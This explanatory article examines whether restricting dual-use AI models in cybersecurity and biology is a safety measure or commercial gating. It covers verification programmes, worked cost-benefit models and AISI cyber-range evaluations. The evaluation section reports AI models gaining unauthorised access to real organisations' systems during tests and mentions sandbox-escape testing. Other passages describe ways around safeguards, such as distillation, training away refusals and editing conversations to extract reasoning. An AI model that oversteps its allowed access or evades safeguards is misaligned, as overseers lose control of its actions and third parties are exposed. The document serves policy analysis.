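# Restricting access to dual-use AI models in cybersecurity and biology: safety measure or commercial gating?

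## What restricted access means and how it came into use

Restricted access means offering an artificial intelligence model, or some of its capabilities, only to users who meet set conditions. Under general availability, any customer who accepts the ordinary terms and pays the listed price can use the model. During 2026, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted models that can find software flaws or assist with biology research. Both companies say the restrictions make misuse less likely. Critics reply that the restrictions also ration scarce computing power, protect sales or serve as publicity.

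### Dual-use capabilities

The abilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. Software security is the plainest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being very hard to break into. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have crashed any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched the vulnerability, but a criminal running the same search would have found it too.

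Defenders look for flaws and also write exploits to prove that those flaws are real. Companies pay for penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists both exploit writing and penetration testing among its dual-use tasks. The risk therefore depends on more than the model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it also depends on who the user is, what evidence there is that they can be trusted, and how much access they have.

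In biology, beneficial and harmful uses both depend on understanding how disease-causing organisms behave. A vaccine developer needs to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises and how the virus changes to escape recognition. Someone who wanted a weapon could use the same knowledge to look for a strain that existing vaccines would not stop. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The word "could" leaves the scientists' purpose open. An AI developer can see the questions users ask a model but has to guess what they do in the laboratory.

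### Three practices that share a name

People use "restricted" and "trusted access" for arrangements that differ in what they deny, and to whom.

A developer can withhold a whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said it did not plan to make generally available. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, became launch partners, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 more that build or maintain critical software. Everyone else had no access, even for harmless uses. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, and it wanted defenders to start repairs first. A defensive head start is a period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers have an equivalent. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) also understood the restriction as a way to give the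 software industry time to prepare, and he thought it sounded necessary.

A developer can instead release a model to everyone and block some of its capabilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A separate program, called a safeguard classifier, checks requests or answers for risky material. If it flags a request, such as one for an exploit, the system either refuses or passes the request to a less capable fallback model, which in June was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the user receives a notice in either case.

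How much the safeguards affect a user depends heavily on the user's job. Anthropic expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that most queries about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology would go to Opus. A virologist would therefore trigger the safeguards far more often than a novelist, who might never do so. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be rerouted too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

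Anthropic has since changed its safeguards several times. In August it loosened those for biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology blocks, but Anthropic applies that figure only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, and still sends research and development queries to its Opus models. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let the public model search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them or scan compiled programs for flaws. It expected this change to reduce cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60 per cent. Part of that drop comes from allowing requests that the old rules blocked, so the percentage does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.2, released in November, brought about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable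 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). All of these figures come from Anthropic.

Finally, a developer can lift the blocks for some users through a verification programme, after checking their identity and purpose. Many programmes have access tiers, each permitting a defined set of tasks. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some of the safeguards lifted. A biologist in Anthropic's life-sciences programme gets safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay on. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

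OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) describes how individuals can verify their identity with a photograph of a government-issued document, which the company Persona processes. OpenAI's existing models then refuse approved users' requests less often. Customers in the highest tiers can get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse legitimate security work less often and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI altered the model itself for these customers, whereas Anthropic describes its public and restricted versions as one model with different safeguards.

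The product names don't show whether a company is restricting a whole model or only some of its uses. "Mythos" at first meant a model that the public could not use. Since June it has meant the less restricted form of a model that the public can use, and unverified customers of Fable 5.2 can use the model but not for certain tasks. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, falls between these two cases. OpenAI limits it to qualified organisations (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), so outsiders cannot use the specialised model at all. They can still use OpenAI's general models and a free plug-in that gives access to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

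### Why control ends with a download

Each of these practices requires the developer, or a cloud company working with it, to run the model on computers that outsiders cannot get into. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its answers. As long as the weights stay on those computers, every request must go through them, where a classifier can block it and a log can record it, and the developer can close the account that sent it.

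A developer's control over a model can weaken even if no one downloads it. OpenAI says it may limit its more permissive models when customers have arranged for it to retain no data or connect through another company's platform, because it can see less about who is using them and why. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for Mythos models so that the company can monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some customers.

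Developers cannot use identity checks to control access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. A classifier is a separate program, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights remain in every copy, but a user with some skill can train them away. The developer can publish a licence that forbids misuse and stop releasing new versions, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

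Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a slower way around the same controls. Anthropic says that copiers often operate on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that this is a safety risk because they can release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. A known way to extract a model's reasoning is to edit earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the reasoning transcript. Anthropic blocked this for new programming accounts when it launched Fable 5.1. The change also makes its product harder for competitors to imitate.

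### From GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly fluent English. It withheld the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replication of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. For GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and let customers send requests to its own servers, at first admitting them from a waiting list.

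The restrictions on cybersecurity and biology followed in 2026:

- On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the initiative through which selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software.
- On 14 April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.
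- On 16 April OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, a group it widened on 11 September to eligible organisations worldwide.
- On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, though US export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5.
- On 1 September, the date given in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and said that its Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants.
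- On 6 October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers, which run from defensive work to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure.
- In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through both verification programmes.

### Telling risk control from commercial gating

Commercial gating means limiting access for business reasons, such as scarce capacity, higher prices, exclusivity or protection from copying. The June release was an unusually clear example. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe for general use, yet included it in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would need to buy usage credits. The company said it would restore Fable 5 to the plans when it had sufficient capacity, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos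 model*. On the same day, it limited Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to vetted partners, but the reason it gave was what the model could do.

Most cases are harder to classify because one restriction can serve both safety and commercial purposes. A company that limits a dangerous model to fifty organisations keeps attackers out and also reduces the load on its processors. The invitation itself becomes valuable. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company's motives don't settle whether a restriction works, since one imposed mainly for business reasons could still reduce risk and a well-intentioned one could fail to.

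One sign that a restriction manages risk, rather than scarcity or sales, is which tasks and users it limits. If danger is the reason, the limits should depend on the task and the user's trustworthiness. They should stay in place even when computing power becomes plentiful or a large customer is willing to pay for access.

The withheld capability also has to give a would-be attacker real uplift, meaning an improvement in performance on a task compared with the other help available. And a general release has to carry marginal risk, the risk it would add beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. A model's restricted status does not show that either condition is met. In OpenAI's own tests on LABBench2, a benchmark of research tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind outperformed the mainline GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. The benchmark measures useful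 research, not weapons work, but the result suggests that a special model that users must apply for may outperform an ordinary one on only some tasks.

Checks on who gets access should stop people who intend harm without turning away most of those who don't, and the blocks should hold when someone tries to get around them. If the aim is to give defenders a head start, they have to use it to repair flaws, not just find them, before attackers catch up. A restriction that did none of this, and eased whenever new processors arrived, would look like commercial gating, whatever reason its developer had announced.

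## The theoretical case for restricting access, and when it fails

The argument for restricting a dual-use model rests on five premises. Each is a claim about the world that evidence could overturn.

1. The model gives would-be attackers real uplift. This is false if they do no better with it than with search engines, published tools and older models, or if it helps only with steps that were never the obstacle.
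2. Attackers lack a close substitute. This is false if they can soon get similar help from an open-weight model, a rival's product, or a stolen or distilled copy.
3. The admission rules keep most attackers out. This is false if impostors pass the checks, if insiders share their access, or if people can trick the public version into doing the blocked work.
4. Admitted defenders use the time well. This is false if the flaws they find are still open when attackers catch up.
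5. Excluded defenders lose less than the restriction saves. This is false if attackers mostly strike organisations outside the programme that would have used the model to protect themselves.

Defenders' diligence matters more when a restriction can only be temporary. If attackers will eventually get the capability, the restriction's only lasting benefit is the repairs defenders make while it is in place. A restriction that kept the capability from attackers permanently would prevent harm even if the defenders with access did nothing.

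### Structured access and differential access

Most of this argument is older than the 2026 programmes. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a trained model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them a copy. Publishing only part of the information is a poor safeguard. Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the code that produces text because its makers worried about offensive output. The model was unusable without such code, but users could find a replacement online that made it fully usable.

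Structured access needs two sets of controls. Controls on use limit who may use the model and for what, for instance through vetting or blocked requests. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model, or building a copy, to escape those limits. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, as GPT-3 did, though Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI's reasons for keeping it there were partly commercial.

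Structured access is mainly a way to prevent misuse. By 2025, researchers were proposing a more active version for cybersecurity, called differential access, in which a developer shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers. How tightly developers should restrict access depends on the model's capabilities. They should promote access to modest capabilities, and may publish the weights. They should manage access to riskier ones, giving trusted users more than the public. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the hacking abilities of a state, they should deny access by default and make exceptions for a few selected users.

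The proposals included four schemes:

- Companies that sell security products to energy suppliers get early access, along with government help, because many energy suppliers have too few specialists to use a model on their own.
- Independent security researchers prove their identity and can then request exploits, which a filter blocks for everyone else.
- A small group of "keystone" defenders, such as the makers of operating systems, uses the model to repair software that many others depend on.
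- Nobody outside gets the model at all. Its operator attacks defenders' systems at their request, imitating a hostile state, and tells them what it learned.

Project Glasswing resembles the keystone group, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programmes resemble the filter for researchers. Supporters of differential access also warned about an "offensive overhang", in which well-resourced attackers have already built or stolen a capability that defenders lack. They therefore wanted defenders to benefit even from a model that almost nobody could use.

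### A worked example

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the premises interact. Suppose that open release of a model would lead to 100 units of harm from attacks each month. A share of that harm, *s*, would happen even under restriction, because attackers would turn to substitutes. Some attackers would also get past the checks, so restriction would prevent only nine-tenths of the rest, or 90 × (1 − *s*) units a month. Open release would also give defenders 120 units of benefit a month. Restriction would preserve half of that, so defenders would lose 60 units.

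If *s* is 0.2, restriction avoids 72 in harm and gives up 60 in benefits, so it is slightly better than open release. If *s* is 0.6, it avoids only 36 and still gives up 60. The break-even point is *s* = 1/3, where 90 × (1 − *s*) equals 60. In this example, restriction becomes worse than open release once substitutes would account for more than a third of the harm, long before attackers can replace everything the model offers.

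Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect restrictions on some capabilities to become increasingly necessary as systems improve. That follows if the potential harm grows faster than the defensive benefit. If both triple, the break-even point stays at a third, and the case for restricting access is no stronger than before.

A developer could also choose a looser restriction. Suppose it admits many more defenders and preserves four-fifths of their benefit, a loss of only 24, but lets through half of the preventable harm instead of a tenth. The table compares each restriction with open release.

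| Share of harm that would happen anyway (*s*) | Net gain from the tight restriction | Net gain from the looser restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.6 | −24 | −4 |

The tight restriction is best only while *s* is below 0.1. The looser one is best between 0.1 and 0.52, and open release is best above that. So as rivals catch up and *s* rises, the developer does better to ease its restriction in stages than to keep the tight one and then drop it entirely.

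How fast rivals are catching up depends on the comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four and five months earlier on a set of narrow hacking tasks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren took this progress as a sign that limiting access no longer made much sense. But a model that matches last winter's best may not be a substitute for the model now under restriction. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model released in July, was still well below the newest closed models on preliminary cyber evaluations.

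When estimating *s*, every developer can argue that a competitor will soon release something similar, and if they all reason this way, they all release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore wanted researchers to disregard what others might publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is sensible for future releases, but it doesn't help with a model that attackers have already downloaded.

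### Who the restriction delays

A single value for *s* hides large differences between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. *s* may be close to 1 for a state intelligence agency and close to 0 for an amateur. In that case, restriction works mainly against amateurs, and its benefit depends on how much damage they would otherwise do.

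Excluded defenders also look for substitutes, but the worked example leaves this out by holding their loss at 60. In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, and a group with a higher rate, λ, tends to find one sooner. If release would be equally useful to both groups, the capability it adds for a group by time *t* is proportional to e^(−λ*t*), the chance that the group still has no substitute, so the slower group gains more from release. If criminals find substitutes faster than hospitals do, a restriction delays the hospitals more than the criminals.

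That alone doesn't justify open release, because release also equips the amateurs. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: continued control, a defender-first period followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Continued control was best in 18.3 per cent of the combinations. That share was only 2.5 per cent in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. When he widened the ranges, continued control was best in 32.3 per cent of the combinations. Still, the results show that the number of amateurs a release would equip can matter as much as how fast the professionals catch up.

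### Why early repairs change the sum

The worked example treats each month separately, but repairs keep preventing harm in later months. Suppose a developer keeps the tight restriction for six months when *s* is 0.6, losing 24 units a month compared with open release, or 144 in all. If repairs made before attackers arrived reduce later harm by 12 units a month, they offset that loss a year after the restriction ends. The lasting effect of repairs can also count against restriction, since an excluded organisation misses repairs that would have protected it for years.

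A head start matters because defence takes more steps than attack. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest as a game in which an AI laboratory first chooses how long defenders will have a new model to themselves. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders ended up little better off. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers still had the previous model, the frequency was 0.26. Withholding the new model from everyone gave defenders no such lead.

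The best head start in the game for Mythos Preview was about 168 days, though that figure is less certain than it looks. Landolt and colleagues took the success rates for finding and fixing flaws from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and had to assume a cost for delay. They also held attackers at the previous generation for the whole period, which assumes that no substitute appears. But 168 days is five and a half months, longer than the lag AISI found on narrow tasks, so a developer that followed the recommendation might still be restricting its model after attackers had something comparable.

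Commey drops the assumption that attackers must wait. His formula gives the probability that defenders install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders get protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it forever would raise that only to 11.1 per cent. With μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the illustrative rates Commey uses as his starting point, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. To show that a head start is working, a developer therefore has to show how quickly fixes are reaching users, not just how long the head start has lasted.

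The policy writer Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a capability spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Restriction can lengthen the buffer, and Toner supports modest delays for that reason, but a permanent ban would have to cover more people and more machines every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of a capability gets harder as more companies can build it. Even nuclear non-proliferation took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary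 Government Intervention?*. It was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that has no equivalent for a file of model weights.

### Why cyber and biological restrictions should differ

In theory, giving defenders a head start works well for software. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, that the patch removes it completely, and that automatic updates can deliver the patch to users. In practice, installation usually lags a patch's release by weeks to months, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Still, a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who maintains the code, which is why Just Security considers limited release uniquely suited to cyber risks.

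Restricting access is difficult in cybersecurity because nearly every organisation needs defending. Schools, hospitals and water companies often run old software that no longer receives patches. Any list of approved users will leave out most of them, and ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that such lists "cannot anticipate who will be attacked next". Some excluded organisations still benefit, because a repair to a widely used browser protects everyone who updates it, but that repair won't fix a hospital's own badly configured network.

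In biology the loss from exclusion can be much smaller. Few scientists need help making a dangerous virus spread more easily or escape a vaccine, though many need help with ordinary virology. If a restriction covers only such dangerous tasks, and legitimate researchers can apply for access, defenders might lose 5 units a month in the worked example instead of 60. The restriction would then break even only when *s* reached about 0.94. A restriction on all of biology would lose this advantage, because it would obstruct the people who develop vaccines and treatments.

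Biological harm can also be harder to reverse than harm from a cyberattack. A company can often restore its computers after an attack, though not the secrecy of stolen data. Nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread between people, and a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Shevlane and Dafoe gave HIV as an example of a virus without one. Monthly averages are misleading here, since the same average could mean steady harm every month or none for decades and then an epidemic. Waiting for clear evidence of harm is reasonable when people can repair the damage, but much less so when the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work and acting late can leave people exposed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards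 to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

However, the first premise is easiest to doubt in biology. A hacker can run a model's exploit immediately, but someone with a model's laboratory instructions still has to carry them out. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than with physical ones, where practical skill remains a substantial barrier. They expect the effect to vary by attacker. A lone actor gains mainly information, while an organised group can combine that information with its members' skills and equipment. A laboratory insider already has the equipment and may also get past the identity checks.

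Substitutes exist in biology too. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 advanced AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Many such tools design proteins or genes but don't give general advice, so they replace only part of what a restricted chatbot offers. Anyone who uses them to design a harmful sequence also has to get the DNA made, and the companies that make DNA can screen orders. Restricting a model is therefore one of several barriers, and it can be worth keeping even if it is imperfect. But screening can also miss harmful sequences, because many systems look for similarity to known dangerous ones, and AI tools can produce sequences that look different but work in the same way.

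For cybersecurity, these differences favour short restrictions with access for many users. The developer should first admit the people whose repairs protect many others, then quickly add those who have to defend themselves, and ease the limits as patches reach users or open-weight models catch up. For biology, the differences favour longer restrictions on a much narrower set of tasks, with individual checks on the few researchers who need help with those tasks. The time gained should go to measures that work whatever model an attacker uses. Toner suggests DNA screening, disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and stockpiles of protective equipment, many of which would take years to put in place.

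### Objections to restriction

Restricting access gives power to the companies that already have the best models. Commey points out that it protects their subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on them, whether or not it gives defenders any advantage. A laboratory that gets those benefits but doesn't bear the losses of excluded defenders will tend to restrict access more than is good for society. According to Just Security, organisations without access may also move their systems to the few large companies that have it. But commercial interest can also favour too much openness. A company may publish its model's weights to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard, and leave others to deal with the misuse.

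Shevlane replied to a version of this objection in 2022, arguing that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Publication may not spread power evenly either. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mostly help the police, because the police have the legal authority to make arrests. People who want a say in how others use a model need some control over access, which a regulator or an independent body could exercise for them. This is a good defence of restriction under outside supervision, but it gives little support to restriction by a company that writes its own admission rules and hears the appeals itself.

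A second objection comes from open-source software, where many programmers believe that code gets safer when more people can examine it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the equivalent case for open weights, that more researchers can audit a system and find its vulnerabilities together. The argument has some merit, because volunteers who maintain obscure programs know things about them that no large company knows, and fifty approved organisations won't examine every program. But Shevlane and Dafoe warned against borrowing it uncritically. When a software flaw is published, its maintainer learns exactly what to repair, but publishing a general ability to find flaws gives attackers that ability and leaves maintainers with the repairs.

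Finding more flaws also helps only if someone can fix them. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defenders' ability to write and test patches affected the outcome more than anyone's ability to discover flaws. Wide access to a model that writes patches could relieve that bottleneck. A developer can offer this access while restricting other uses. Anthropic, for example, let the public search for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 but kept exploit development restricted. The case for wide access is therefore stronger for finding and repairing flaws than for turning them into working attacks.

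Restriction can also lead officials to believe that they have contained a danger when one company has merely withheld one product. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISI reported similar scores on expert hacking tasks for another developer's model. Restrictions still delay particular attacks on particular products, but for less time than the public debate assumes. One reply is that most attackers lack the skill to build the software that gets the best out of a weaker model. The paper answers that state-backed groups and organised criminals have the skill, and that everyone else can copy such software once somebody publishes it. However, a rival's closed model is not automatically a substitute, since its developer may have restricted it too.

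The remedy for false confidence is to say in advance what would end the restriction. Commey lists events that should reopen the decision, including the release of comparable foreign weights, a sharp fall in the cost of running a model, and defenders' failure to install the protections they promised. The last calls for judgement, because slow repairs might mean that defenders need more time or that the wrong defenders have access. Only a need for more time would be a reason to extend the restriction.

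## Tests of cyber capability and of safeguards

The first premise, that a restricted model gives would-be attackers real uplift, is easier to test in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can give a model a program or a simulated network and see whether it breaks in. These tests measure what the model can do alone, not how much it improves a person's work. But a person needs little skill to direct a model that can carry out an attack alone, so success is reasonable, though indirect, evidence of uplift.

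### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

When developers announce a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers three main cyber tests. The easiest was Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. A perfect score can't show how much better a model is than its rivals, and Anthropic said that Cybench was no longer very informative.

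CyberGym is closer to real work, because the model has to reproduce a known flaw in a real open-source program from a general description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had scored 67 per cent, so the new model was moderately better on this test.

The gap was much wider for exploits. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147, whose flaws Mozilla had since repaired, and asked it to turn one of them into a working exploit. In earlier work with Mozilla, Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, however, so the 250 attempts were a less varied test than they might seem. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. In all, it exploited four different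 flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code. An attacker with one of these exploits would still have had to escape the sandbox to take over someone's computer. Anthropic said it withheld the model mainly because of its cyber capabilities, and noted that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on catastrophic risks, had not required this.

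### AISI's simulated network takeover

In AISI's own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a single skill, whereas a real attack on a company requires a chain of dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

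To test that, AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines on four sub-networks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It was the first model to take over the network, which it did in three attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

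Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on this range, which would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying. The model could keep trying because the range had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a real network, one of the seven failed attempts might have alerted the security team and ended the attack. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Other outside testers, whose findings Anthropic published, asked an early version to break out of a correctly configured and fully updated sandbox, and it found no new way to do so.

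AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic soon gave AISI a newer version of the model, also called Mythos Preview, which took over the network in six of ten attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

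OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached scores similar to Mythos Preview's within weeks. In AISI's comparison, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 per cent of the expert tasks, and The Decoder gives 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. In AISI's first report, Mythos Preview's score was 73 per cent. On The Last Ones, the first figure for GPT-5.5 was two successes in ten attempts, and AISI later reported three.

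AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measuring each task by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the set, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. If progress continues at about this pace, a test result that justifies restricting a model in spring will be ordinary for models by winter.

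### A harder network

By July, models that any customer could buy were doing as well as the restricted ones on these ranges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one such model, quotes AISI's findings. An early version of Opus 5 took over The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. No model had yet finished "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic protections, such as anti-virus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 had, though it completed fewer steps on average. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small networks with weak security.

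In all these ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI planted no route in its hardest range, "Zero Energy", and added much stronger protection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models got in anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

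Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. The models started with a network connection but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A petty criminal could afford either sum, so the price of running a model is not much of a barrier at this level.

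This is stronger evidence than The Last Ones, but AISI attached several caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a set-up mistake let the models skip a stage of the attack. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one.

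Between January and the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four cybersecurity tests. They had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The incidents show that a model can gain unauthorised access to systems that nobody built for a test, although four incidents can't give a success rate against real defences. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Mythos Preview later outperformed. Some real break-ins therefore did not need a model of the restricted class.

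### AISLE's counter-test

The security firm AISLE disputed how exclusive Mythos Preview's abilities were. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models he tested recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens. AISLE runs a flaw-finding system that can use any developer's model, so it benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

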